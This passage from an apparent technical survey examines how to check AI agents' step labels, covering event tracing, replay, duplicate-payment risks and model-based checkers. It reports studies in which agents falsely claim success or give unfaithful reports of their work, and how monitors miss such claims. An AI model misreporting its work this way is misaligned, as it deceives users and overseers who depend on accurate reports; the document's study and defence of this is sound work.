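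Timing is good at ruling causes out, provided that the clocks agree, but weak at establishing them. Suppose the sync program writes a file at random moments, once every ten seconds on average, and a checker attributes to the agent any write within half a second of a step. The chance that an unrelated write falls into one such window is:

P = 1 − e^(−0.5/10) ≈ 5%

Over 20 steps with separate windows, the chance of at least one false match rises to 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%.

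### Tools that connect an agent's output to system events

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combine several of these signals. Their tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the core of the operating system. It reads the agent's exchanges with its language model after decryption, and records events such as program starts, file openings and network connections. It then links a model response to later events in three ways:

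- Process lineage connects the agent to the programs it starts, the programs those start, and so on.
- Temporal proximity connects a response to events in a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Argument matching looks for file names, web addresses or commands from the response in the details of the events.

A second language model reads the combined record and looks for suspicious behaviour. In one case, the tool reduced 521 events to 37 before this review. Three programming tasks took 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% longer with the tool running, each measured over three runs. Zheng and colleagues give no figure for how many links were correct, so their results don't establish how accurate the method is.

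The links also depend on the agent's own family of processes and on short delays. If an agent schedules a script, a system program may run it hours later, outside both limits. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each new prompt a label inside the operating system. A program with the label passes it to any file it writes, and any program that later opens the file receives the label too. In one test, this connected a scheduled script's later actions to the exchange in which the agent had created the script.

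AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%, while AgentSight slowed the same tasks by 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often their labels spread too far or fail to spread. If every program on the computer reads one labelled settings file, for instance, a simple version of the method would connect the agent to nearly everything. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt.

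*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows files in a similar way but does not read the agent's prompts. In the test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program read it later. The tool reconstructed the expected chain in all 30 runs for each of two versions on two types of computer, and it increased running time by an average of between 0.2% and 3.5%. This is good evidence that the result is repeatable, but all the runs followed one prepared scenario.

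Agent-Warden also links a parent program to whatever its child program touched, even if the parent never used the result. This keeps short-lived helpers in the record but creates some false links. The tool cannot detect changes made through memory-mapped files, which programs edit as if they were ordinary memory, and its file markers are lost when the system restarts.

None of these tests involved an agent that works by clicking in other programs, which is a serious gap for step labels. A coding agent usually starts the command that writes a file, so the agent and the command share a process lineage. A computer-using agent may instead click Save in a word processor that the user had already opened. The word processor is not the agent's child process, and its process identifier is the same whether the agent or the user clicked. The checker then needs the log of input events as well as the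 record of the write.

Even a complete chain of records shows only which event led to which in the system. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that records links from a model call to a tool, a system operation and a resource, but does not treat them as proof that the model's intention caused the result. The recorded chain may be enough to support a label such as "Saved the invoice", but it is not enough for "Archived the invoices because Dana asked", which also gives a reason for the action.

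### Overlapping steps and joint effects

Snapshots before and after each step work best if one step finishes before the next begins. Suppose an agent starts a large download at 14:00:00 and unpacks an archive into the same folder ten seconds later. A diff around the second step will contain the unpacked files and perhaps the finished download. Process identifiers can show which files came from which step if different programs wrote them. If the same browser is downloading two files, the checker has to match each file to its web address or request. When no record distinguishes the steps, the checker can give one verdict on the group, such as "Steps 4 and 5 added these three files".

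Other effects have more than one cause. Suppose step 3 saves the March invoice in a folder and step 5 makes that folder public. Nobody outside the company could read the invoice without both steps. Let v be 1 if the invoice is public and 0 if it isn't:

| Steps included | v |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only the save | 0 |
| Only the sharing | 0 |
| Both | 1 |

Removing either step from the full run lowers v from 1 to 0, so each appears responsible for the whole effect. The two effects add up to 2, although only one invoice became public. If the checker instead adds each step by itself to an empty run, both effects are 0.

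Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses Shapley values to divide the credit. A Shapley value is a step's average contribution over every order in which the steps could join the run. For the save, there are two orders:

φ(save) = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½

The sharing also receives ½, and the shares add up to the total effect of 1. In a simulated test with two jointly responsible steps, Shah's method estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for them and roughly zero for an irrelevant third step. The total was 0.909, close to the correct 0.91. Shah validated the method only on artificial models with planted causes, so the results don't show how well it works on real agents.

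A user who wants to know why the invoice became public needs the names of both steps more than their shares. A comparison made immediately after each step would attribute the exposure entirely to step 5, because the invoice was already in the folder. That attribution is right for the label "Made the folder public", but someone trying to prevent a recurrence will also want to know that step 3 put the invoice there.

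In the opposite case, either of two steps is enough to cause the change. If steps 2 and 6 both turn on automatic backup, removing either one leaves backup on. A checker that removes one step at a time from the finished run would therefore mark both as having no effect. Comparing the states right after step 2 avoids this error because step 6 has not happened yet.

### Three uses of replay

Replay can test causes directly, but people use the word for three different procedures.

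| Procedure | What the checker does | What the result can support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running the log | Restores the starting state and repeats the recorded actions | The actions can produce the recorded state | Whether they produced it in the original run |
| Re-running without one step | Restores the state before the step and waits instead of acting | The change depends on the step | Whether it also depends on other steps |
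| Playing back server responses | Runs the local software and answers its requests with stored replies | The local state follows from those replies | Whether the server did what the replies reported |

Replaying the invoice log could show that typing the recorded path and clicking Save creates Invoice_March.docx. If the file does not appear, the original label may still be true, because the replay may have started from a slightly different state.

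Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) measured this problem in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They saved 24 states from a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each state five times and let a fixed program, rather than a language model, continue from it. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

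The snapshots had left out how far the original program had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. Each copy started at the same wrong place in the sequence, so the copies had the same tool failures as one another but not the same ones as the original run. When the researchers also restored the position, all 24 states matched. Agreement between replays is therefore weak evidence that any of them matches the original. The checker needs to compare an unchanged replay with the recorded run before drawing conclusions from a changed one.

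The comparison should cover the intermediate steps as well as the final result. In this experiment the program retried failed tools, so every run received the same final grade, and a checker that compared only the grades would have missed all the differences.

Leaving out a step estimates S₁*. The simplest way to do this is to remove the step from the log and run everything else, but later actions may then make no sense. For example, if the omitted click opened the Save dialog, the file name typed next goes into the document. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) raises a related objection, that when whole tasks are repeated, later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test. Its method keeps everything before the chosen point fixed.

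A label checker can do the same and stop soon after the step. It restores two copies of the state from before the step, repeats the action in one, waits for the same length of time in the other, and compares the results. No language model has to make new decisions.

Shah's method instead looks for the decision that led to a bad outcome. It replaces one step with a fresh decision by the same model and lets the model continue. All the later decisions change too, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step whose replacement still clearly changes the outcome. In Shah's example, an agent decides to issue an improper refund and issues it one step later. The decision may be the cause a developer needs to fix, but the label "Issued the refund" belongs to the later step. *ReplayRCA* (2026) likewise scores steps by how much replacing them changes the outcome,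 without asking a model to judge the cause.

If the environment behaves randomly, one pair of runs is not enough. Suppose a file changes in all 20 runs with a step and in 6 of 20 runs without it, because the sync program sometimes changes the file anyway. The estimated effect is:

20/20 − 6/20 = 70 percentage points

This would be strong evidence that the step can cause the change. The checker would still need the process identifier to tell whether the sync program changed the file first in the original run.

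Playing back stored server responses takes fewer resources and is safer than contacting the server again, because nothing leaves the computer. It can show, for example, whether a mail program puts a downloaded attachment in the right folder. But it cannot show whether the server acted on a request. If the original log records that the server accepted the invoice email, playback will return the same response every time, even if the service lost the message or has since closed down.

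### Why a replay may differ or do harm

Some differences come from the clock. A label "Saved today's sales report" may be true on Tuesday, but repeating the same clicks on Wednesday will save a different report. A checker can set the restored computer's clock back, but the website will still use the real date. Language models are another source of variation. Shah notes that hosted models can give different answers even at their least random setting. Repeating the recorded actions avoids this variation because the model no longer chooses them.

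Logins also expire. When the checker restores last week's browser, the server may reject its session and show a login page, so text meant for an address field goes into the user name field. If a website's buttons have moved, the click at (812, 640) that pressed Save in the invoice log may land on Delete. Before repeating each action, the checker should confirm that the page matches the recorded one, and stop if it doesn't.

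The most serious risk of replay is repeating a remote effect. If the log contains a payment, replaying the log may send a second one. The 2026 paper *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* gives the example of a school that needs one laptop. An agent saves its state and then compares two suppliers, and a careless restore or merge could result in the school paying both.

Many services use an idempotency key to prevent duplicates. This is an identifier that marks repeated requests as the same operation, so that the service performs it only once. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds one from four pieces of information:

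k = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time period)

If the checker resends a recorded payment with its original key, a service that still has the key on record should not charge twice. But if the software recalculates the key during a replay a week later, the key will differ because the time period has changed, and the service may accept a second payment. Some services offer no such key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one checkout interface allowed requests without a key, and that in its model, repeating such a request could repeat the payment and the order.

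The agent's model can't be relied on to supply the identifiers, according to a pilot in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026). Recognizing duplicates by their contents would catch most repeated writes, but could also block a genuine second payment of the same amount.

The protection against duplicates also creates a problem for the checker. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes that a tool receiving the same key twice within 24 hours should return the stored result of the first call without acting again. A live replay then receives a normal success response even though nothing new has happened on the server. The checker can discover this only by comparing the server's records from before and after the replay.

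A replay should run in an isolated copy of the environment that blocks outgoing requests or sends them to a test server. Its result is evidence only about that copy. For example, it can show that a click on "Pay" sends a payment request for the right amount, but not that the bank moved the money in the original run.

### Saving and restoring local and remote state together

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can restore some remote changes along with local ones. It saves "statepoints", which combine the files and running programs in an isolated environment with a position in the log of requests to remote services. To save a statepoint, the system waits for current operations to finish, freezes the programs, copies the local state and records the log position.

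It returns to a statepoint by restoring the local copy and undoing the remote changes made since then, most recent first. The remote service doesn't need a snapshot feature, but every request has to pass through a proxy, a program between the agent and the service that works out how to undo each request. The prototype does this for SQL, a common database language. The proxy saves the old rows before a change and the identifiers of the affected rows after it, all in the same transaction as the change.

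Guo and colleagues measured the added time by recording agents' tool calls and replaying the same calls on each system, because the agents might have acted differently in a second run. Planarian saved a statepoint after every call.

| Tasks | Extra time with Planarian | Extra time with full copies of local state |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software configuration tasks | Less than 3% | 59% |
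| 50 database tasks, including remote state | 3% | Not reported |

Most of the saving comes from copying only what has changed and from doing the work while the agent waits for its language model. Each database request took 1.3 times as long, but the requests were so short that this added less than 0.3% to the total time.

The paper tests recovery and exploration, not attribution, but a checker could use the same functions to estimate S₁*. For the label "Corrected Dana's address in the customer database", it would save a statepoint before the step, let the agent act, and record the database. It would then return to the statepoint, wait for as long as the step had taken, record the database again, and compare the two records. Copying the programs' memory should also preserve the position in any random-number sequence stored there, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshots lacked. Guo and colleagues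 do not measure how closely a restored run matches the original.

The two versions would have to run one after the other. Planarian can split the local environment into parallel copies, but it blocks a copy's access to any remote service that cannot branch its data. It also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent uses. If a colleague edits Dana's record during the test, undoing the agent's change could overwrite the colleague's edit, and that edit could appear in the comparison as the agent's. The assumption does not hold for the shared Finance folder, where attribution is hardest.

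Planarian rejects any remote request that it can't undo. A checker could therefore use this method for a database correction, but not for the label "emailed it to Dana", because no later request can undo a sent email. For that label, the best evidence of cause is a request identifier that connects the agent's click on Send to the mail service's record of the message.

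## Who or what does the checking, and how often it errs

A program, a model or a person has to compare the evidence from request identifiers, diffs and read-backs with the step's label. The checker may accept a false label or flag a true one as false. How often it makes each error depends largely on the information available to it.

| Checker | What it receives | What it handles well | How it typically errs |
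|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Stored state and a test written in advance | Exact names, values and counts | The test is wrong or leaves something out |
| Model that reads the transcript | The agent's messages, actions and tool replies | Runs in which the agent admits a problem | It takes confident wording as proof |
| Model that compares claims with records | Each claim and the stored record of the work | Claims that a log entry or test result can settle | It misses a mismatch or demands unnecessary proof |
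| Model that queries the live environment | The machine as the agent left it | Files and settings that nobody copied during the run | It misreads what it finds, or changes it |

### Fixed programs

A fixed program gives the same verdict every time it sees the same state, and it costs little to run. Its errors come from the test itself, which can accept incorrect work or reject correct work. Abrich's audit, for example, found tests that accepted duplicate payment requests. *VeriCUA* compared its verdicts on 814 recorded runs with those of the benchmarks' official tests and found that they differed on 81. A model from a different family then judged those 81 runs without seeing either verdict. It agreed with VeriCUA on 51 and with the official test on 20, and could not decide on 10.

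That model saw only the agent's log and up to ten screenshots per run, so the 51 cases are only suspected errors. They still matter for interpreting other studies, because most error rates for model checkers are calculated by taking an official test as the correct answer.

Benchmark designers can write a test for each task, but a step label can contain almost any claim. A checker for labels therefore needs either general tests, such as "this file exists and is new", or a model that writes a test for each label. The model can write a test that looks for the data in the wrong place, and the result can then be wrong even if the program runs the test correctly.

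### Models that read the transcript

A simpler approach is to give a language model the transcript and ask whether the agent succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents falsely claim success and how well such judges detect these false claims.

The larger of the two collections contains 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, by eight models that include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark compares each run's final state with the correct result, and 1,730 runs failed this check. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" marked a false success, and those such as "I cannot" marked an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. A human reviewer checked 200 of the classifications and agreed with 91.5% of them.

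False successes made up 45–48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. The simulated customer in telecom can check the state independently, which may make false claims harder to sustain, but one domain with 15 false successes is too little evidence to establish this. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

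These percentages describe failed runs only. Across all 9,876 runs, 616 were false successes, or about 6%. That figure only approximates the rate of false statements. If an agent cancels one reservation, truthfully reports it and forgets a second, the task fails and the message matches the pattern for false success, even though a label saying that the agent cancelled the first reservation would be true.

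The second collection comes from AppWorld, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Advani used two agent designs that sometimes recorded "fail". Of their 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

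To test the judges, Advani turned each answer into a suspicion score s and computed the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s_false > s_true) + ½ P(s_false = s_true)

Five models judged a sample of 295 τ²-bench runs under five sets of instructions, including a checklist and a turn-by-turn review. Three of the models also received the full task specification. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The highest score was 0.640, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when it read the transcript without the agent's closing message. It scored 0.576 when it read the full transcript.

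The improvement fits Advani's explanation that judges treat a confident ending as evidence of success. In a separate comparison of failed runs, three judges rated how likely each run was to be complete on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated runs that ended with confident language 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs in which the agent admitted failure.

On AppWorld, the best judge reached an AUROC of only 0.54, but this is much weaker evidence against judges because the comparison set contained only false successes and honest failures. Every run had failed, so a perfect judge of task completion would give both groups the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5.

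### Classifiers that predict false claims

Advani also trained simple text classifiers that count words and pairs of words, give more weight to those that appear in fewer transcripts, and learn which combinations accompany false success. A version built from decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks absent from training and 0.95 on AppWorld, where the input was the sequence of API calls.

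The lower figure is more relevant to labels because it measures how well a checker distinguishes false successes from true ones. The AppWorld classifier distinguished false successes from failures that the agent reported as failures, which anyone can do by reading the status the agent recorded.

A classifier scores a run from the agent's words and calls, without checking whether a refund or reservation went through. It learns, for example, that an AppWorld agent that keeps reading payment records and then reports completion has often changed nothing. Two runs with the same words and calls therefore get the same score, even if the refund arrived in only one.

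Patterns also vary between domains. When Advani trained the classifiers on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, the average AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised one version's AUROC to 0.83. In another test, GPT-4o rewrote the last messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success. The classifier gave only 10 of the 50 rewritten runs a probability above 50% of being false successes.

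Classifiers are still useful for deciding what to check first. When the decision-tree version flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its alarms were false. A system could use the classifier's score to decide which labels to send for a state check, but the score can't justify marking a label "contradicted", because the classifier hasn't compared the claim with the recorded state.

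### Comparing each claim with the record

Yang and colleagues, who studied false reports by coding agents, obtained much better results from a model judge. Their system, FaithDetector, gives GPT-6 Astra an agent's report on its work and the record of the conversation and tool use that preceded it. The model finds the checkable claims, compares each with the record and returns a verdict with the relevant excerpts. Its instructions draw on the researchers' categories of unfaithful claims. The model isn't given anything that happened after the report, such as a user's complaint.

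The comparison method used the same model and material, with only the request "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Yang and colleagues scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Faithful claims passed | 97.76% | 95.83% |

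One report described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them only after a click on a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference, while the plain prompt found no clear problem in that part of the report.

FaithDetector can also require too much proof. It wrongly flagged a claim about the "npm install" command mentioned earlier because nobody had checked afterwards for the file that the command normally creates. The annotators accepted the claim, and the plain prompt produced the same verdict.

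These results can be roughly converted to AUROC, the measure Advani uses. For a checker that answers only yes or no, AUROC is the average of the share of false claims it catches and the share of true claims it passes. FaithDetector scores 0.92 and the plain prompt 0.78, compared with 0.64 for Advani's best judge.

Newer models may explain part of the difference, since GPT-6 Astra came out a year or more after most of Advani's judges. Even the plain prompt, which had no special procedure, did better than those judges. The rise from 0.78 with the plain prompt to 0.92 with FaithDetector suggests that the procedure helped too. But FaithDetector differs from the plain prompt in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of checking one claim at a time.

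The questions also differed. Advani asked the judges whether a whole task was complete, so they had to work out everything the customer wanted and notice anything missing. A checker given a claim about a scrolling list knows from the claim which code to read.

The source of the ground truth may matter most. Yang and colleagues labelled each claim by comparing it with the record, gave the detector that same record, and left out claims the record could not settle. FaithDetector's figures therefore measure how well a model judges claims when it has enough evidence. In τ²-bench, the correct answer comes from the state of the environment, and the transcript may not contain the deciding fact. If an agent's log lists a file as saved but the disk is empty, a detector that receives only the log will probably accept the claim.

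No experiment has varied these three factors separately. Advani's results are a good reason not to rely on asking a model a general question about a transcript, but they don't show that models are poor at comparing a specific claim with a specific record.

### Hiding the agent's account from the checker

If confident wording misleads a checker, the checker can work without it. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026; not the group that built FaithDetector) describes an agent with such a check. The agent works mainly through code and passes work to a screen-using helper when code isn't enough. When the agent declares a task finished, a separate checker starts with a fresh context.

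This checker receives the user's instruction and access to the machine, including a shell, files and web pages. It doesn't see the agent's messages, its plan or its reasons for thinking the work is done. It has to find the requested result for itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If something is missing, it sends the agent back to work up to three times, each time with a description of what is missing.

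In one example, an agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The checker read the calendar's own data store, found only 8 events, and rejected the work. A checker that accepted the agent's file in the Downloads folder, which contained all 14, would have passed it.

The same rule works for step labels. If an agent writes "Email sent successfully" to a text file and then labels the step "Emailed the invoice to Dana", the file is only another copy of the agent's claim. But Invoice_March.docx is good evidence for the label "Saved the March invoice", even though the agent made that file too, because the label is about the file itself. A label checker has to see the label, but it can work without the agent's reasoning or any tests the agent wrote.

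The researchers ran StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 long desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0. The checker gave final verdicts on 105 of them.

| Result according to the benchmark | Checker passed it | Checker rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28 | 1 |
| Imperfect | 68 | 8 |

The checker was right in eight of its nine rejections, but it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results, or 89%. These figures count only final verdicts, so they leave out faults that the checker found and the agent then repaired. The checker sent the agent back in 28 tasks, six of which ended fully correct. The agent completed 29 tasks with the checker and 25 without it. The imperfect results include some that earned most of the available points, so 89% is not the rate at which such a checker would accept false labels.

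Only 14 of the 68 mistaken passes involved faults the checker was designed to catch, such as a missing or misplaced file. Most of the others involved a wrong value or a misread instruction. Yang and colleagues attribute these misses to the agent and the checker interpreting the same source in the same wrong way, so hiding the agent's account from the checker made no difference.

Simple arithmetic shows how much shared mistakes matter. Let two checkers each miss a share p of false claims, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The share that both miss is:

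P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, together they miss 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 12%, and with a correlation of 1 they miss 20%, so the second checker adds nothing. Using a different model for the second checker may reduce the correlation. Using a different kind of evidence can reduce it further, for instance when ordinary code adds up the lines of an invoice instead of a second model reading the total.

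### Querying the live environment

Models judge agents' work better when they have access to the machine, but the size of the benefit varies. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without this access on 155 tasks and 516 answers or recorded runs, covering web research, files and databases, and office documents. For files, databases and documents, the researchers rebuilt the final state by replaying the agent's actions, then let the judging model inspect it with tools.

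The judges' scores are F1 values, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Precision is the share of accepted work that was correct, and recall is the share of correct work that the judge accepted. With access, average F1 rose from 59.0% to 72.4% for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5% to 77.3% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

The averages don't show that on file tasks, the tools hardly helped DeepSeek catch failed runs. It accepted about half of them both without access and with it (49.8% and 49.3%), although the share of successful runs that it wrongly rejected fell from 30% to 9%. GPT-5 mini improved more on spreadsheets, where the share of failed runs that it accepted fell from 37% to 9%.

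Most of the remaining errors came after the judge had obtained evidence. For DeepSeek on file tasks, Shi and colleagues attribute about 56% of the errors to misread tool output and 37% to bad reasoning from correct evidence. In one run, an agent was told to move all files with duplicate contents to a separate folder but left one copy of each in place. The judge found all seven pairs and considered the strict reading, under which both copies should move, but accepted the looser reading as "defensible".

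In another failure, an agent had to find a mathematics paper and rename it "answer.html". The judge looked for that file, found that it didn't exist and wrote that the agent had not created it, but the system still recorded a pass. The researchers suspect that the judge ran out of its allowance before giving a final verdict, or that the software read the wrong part of its output. A checking program should treat a missing or garbled verdict as "undetermined", never as a pass.

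*VeriCUA* sets stricter rules for how evidence leads to a verdict. Its verifier first looks at the applications and their data, then splits the instruction into separate requirements. It marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, which correspond to supported, contradicted and undetermined. When the verifier has access to the machine, one reading of stored data is enough for "met", but "unmet" requires two separate readings that refute the requirement. The verifier can use the agent's completion message to decide where to look, but not as proof.

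The researchers compared the verifier with a model that saw only the last screenshot and with a program that a model wrote for each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives the share of failed runs that each accepted, and how often VeriCUA reached a verdict.

| Tasks | Screenshot judge | Generated program | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
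| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion, more than either alternative. Part of its advantage comes from leaving hard cases undecided, because the researchers counted undecided runs as rejections. Counting them this way makes sense when choosing successful runs for training, but a user who sees the label should be told that the run is undecided.

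When VeriCUA did reach a verdict, it was right in 95.1%, 88.7% and 91.6% of cases on the three sets of tasks. Its true error rate on OSWorld may be lower than the table shows. It accepted 28 runs that the official test had marked as failures, and the researchers believe the test was wrong about roughly 18 of them.

Access to stored data made the biggest difference to how many cases the verifier could settle. On AndroidWorld, it decided 45% of runs when it could only look at the screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It accepted 3 of 41 failed runs in both cases. The greater coverage takes time, since one check of a phone task took about 97 seconds, compared with 60 for the generated program. At 97 seconds each, checking every label in a 20-step list would take more than half an hour, so it makes sense to reserve live checks for claims that the checker can't settle from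 stored records.

### When the checker changes what it checks

A checker that explores a live machine can change the state it is meant to verify. Opening an email may mark it as read, so a checker that opens Dana's reply can make the label "Left Dana's reply unread" false. Opening a document may create a lock file or update the list of recent documents. A one-time download link may stop working after the checker follows it.

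A checker that changes the environment while checking one step can cause an error in its verdict on the next. If it creates a file after the snapshot for step 3 but before step 4 begins, that file will appear in the diff for step 4. The checker may then report that the agent created the file and failed to mention it. The program should take a new "before" snapshot after each check, or do all its checking on a copy of the environment.

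In *VeriCUA*, the verifier can call only operations from a fixed list of reads, and the software rejects inputs that could run other commands. Before and after the check, the software also hashes the stored data that the verifier is set to read, then compares the hashes. On AndroidWorld, the verifier works on a saved copy of the phone, which the researchers can restore in about 15 seconds. It reads the clipboard last because reading it disturbs the screen.

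StateAct's checker can't use the agent's file editor, but it can still change files through its shell. A read-only user account would give stronger protection. For remote systems, which the checker usually can't copy, a read-only access key serves the same purpose. Even reading can change some services, which record each visit or mark a message as seen, so the checker should look at existing logs and responses before it sends a new query.

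### How many alarms are right

An error rate from one study doesn't tell users how far to trust an alarm in another setting. That also depends on the base rate, which is the share of labels that are false to begin with. Let p be the base rate, r the share of false claims that the checker catches and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The probability that an alarm is right is:

P(false claim | alarm) = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

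For FaithDetector, r is 0.8698 and f is 1 − 0.9776 = 0.0224. The table applies these rates to 10,000 claims.

| Share of claims that are false | False claims caught | False claims missed | True claims flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,740 | 260 | 179 | 91% |
| 5% | 435 | 65 | 213 | 67% |
| 2% | 174 | 26 | 220 | 44% |

The checker has the same error rates in every row. When false claims are rare, it examines many more true ones, and the small share of these it wrongly flags can outnumber the false claims it catches. FaithDetector's published precision of about 91% was measured on a collection in which roughly one claim in five was unfaithful. If only 2% of an agent's labels are false, most alarms will be mistaken.

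Labels that pass the check are more likely to be correct when fewer of the claims being checked are false. About 3.2% of passed claims are false when 20% of all claims are false, and about 0.3% when 2% are.

These calculations assume that r and f stay the same, which may not hold for short labels on mouse clicks. Nobody yet has a good estimate of the base rate for such labels. An operator can estimate it by carefully checking a random sample of labels by hand, including ones that passed, because checking only the alarms would leave out the false labels that the checker missed.

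Small error rates also add up over a list of labels. If a run has 20 labels, all true, and the checker flags each with a probability of 2.24%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9776²⁰, or about 36%.

A second check of each flagged label can reduce this problem. An alarm multiplies the odds that a claim is false by r/f, which is about 39 for FaithDetector. If 2% of claims are false, the odds are 1 to 49, and one alarm raises them to about 0.8 to 1, a probability of 44%. A second alarm with the same error rates would raise the probability to about 97%, but only if the two checkers make unrelated mistakes. Reading the file or querying the server might meet that condition, but asking the same model to read the same log again won't.

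### Showing the verdict next to the label

An alarm may well be wrong, so a red mark next to a label is not enough. The display should also show the evidence so that the user can judge the alarm. For the invoice label, it could look like this.

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Saved the March invoice to the Finance folder | Supported | Invoice_March.docx is new in Finance; a program matched its month and total to the open document at 14:03 |
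| Emailed it to Dana | Undetermined | The mail service accepted the message at 14:02:56; no delivery report as of 14:10 |

Each entry gives the object and the time of the check. The first entry also shows that a program compared the values. If a model had read a screenshot instead, the entry should record that, because the two methods fail in different ways. A classifier's suspicion score should not go in the verdict column, though the system can use it to decide which claims to check next.

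Yang and colleagues recommend a similar form for agents' reports, in which each claim names the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin, an add-on for a larger program, with a simulated version of that program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should instead report that the test with the simulated program passed and that startup in the real one "remains to be checked".

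The researchers present this as a design proposal and say its effect on readers' decisions is untested. They also describe a study by Ferdowsi and colleagues in which one programmer, while checking AI-written code, relied on a comment that described behaviour the program didn't have. A verdict could mislead in the same way if users read the word "supported" and ignore the evidence beside it.

A test of the display should therefore include some wrong verdicts. One group of users could see only the verdicts, and another could see the verdicts with their evidence. The test would measure how often each group acts correctly, for example by resending an email that bounced or leaving a correct file alone when the checker raises a false alarm.
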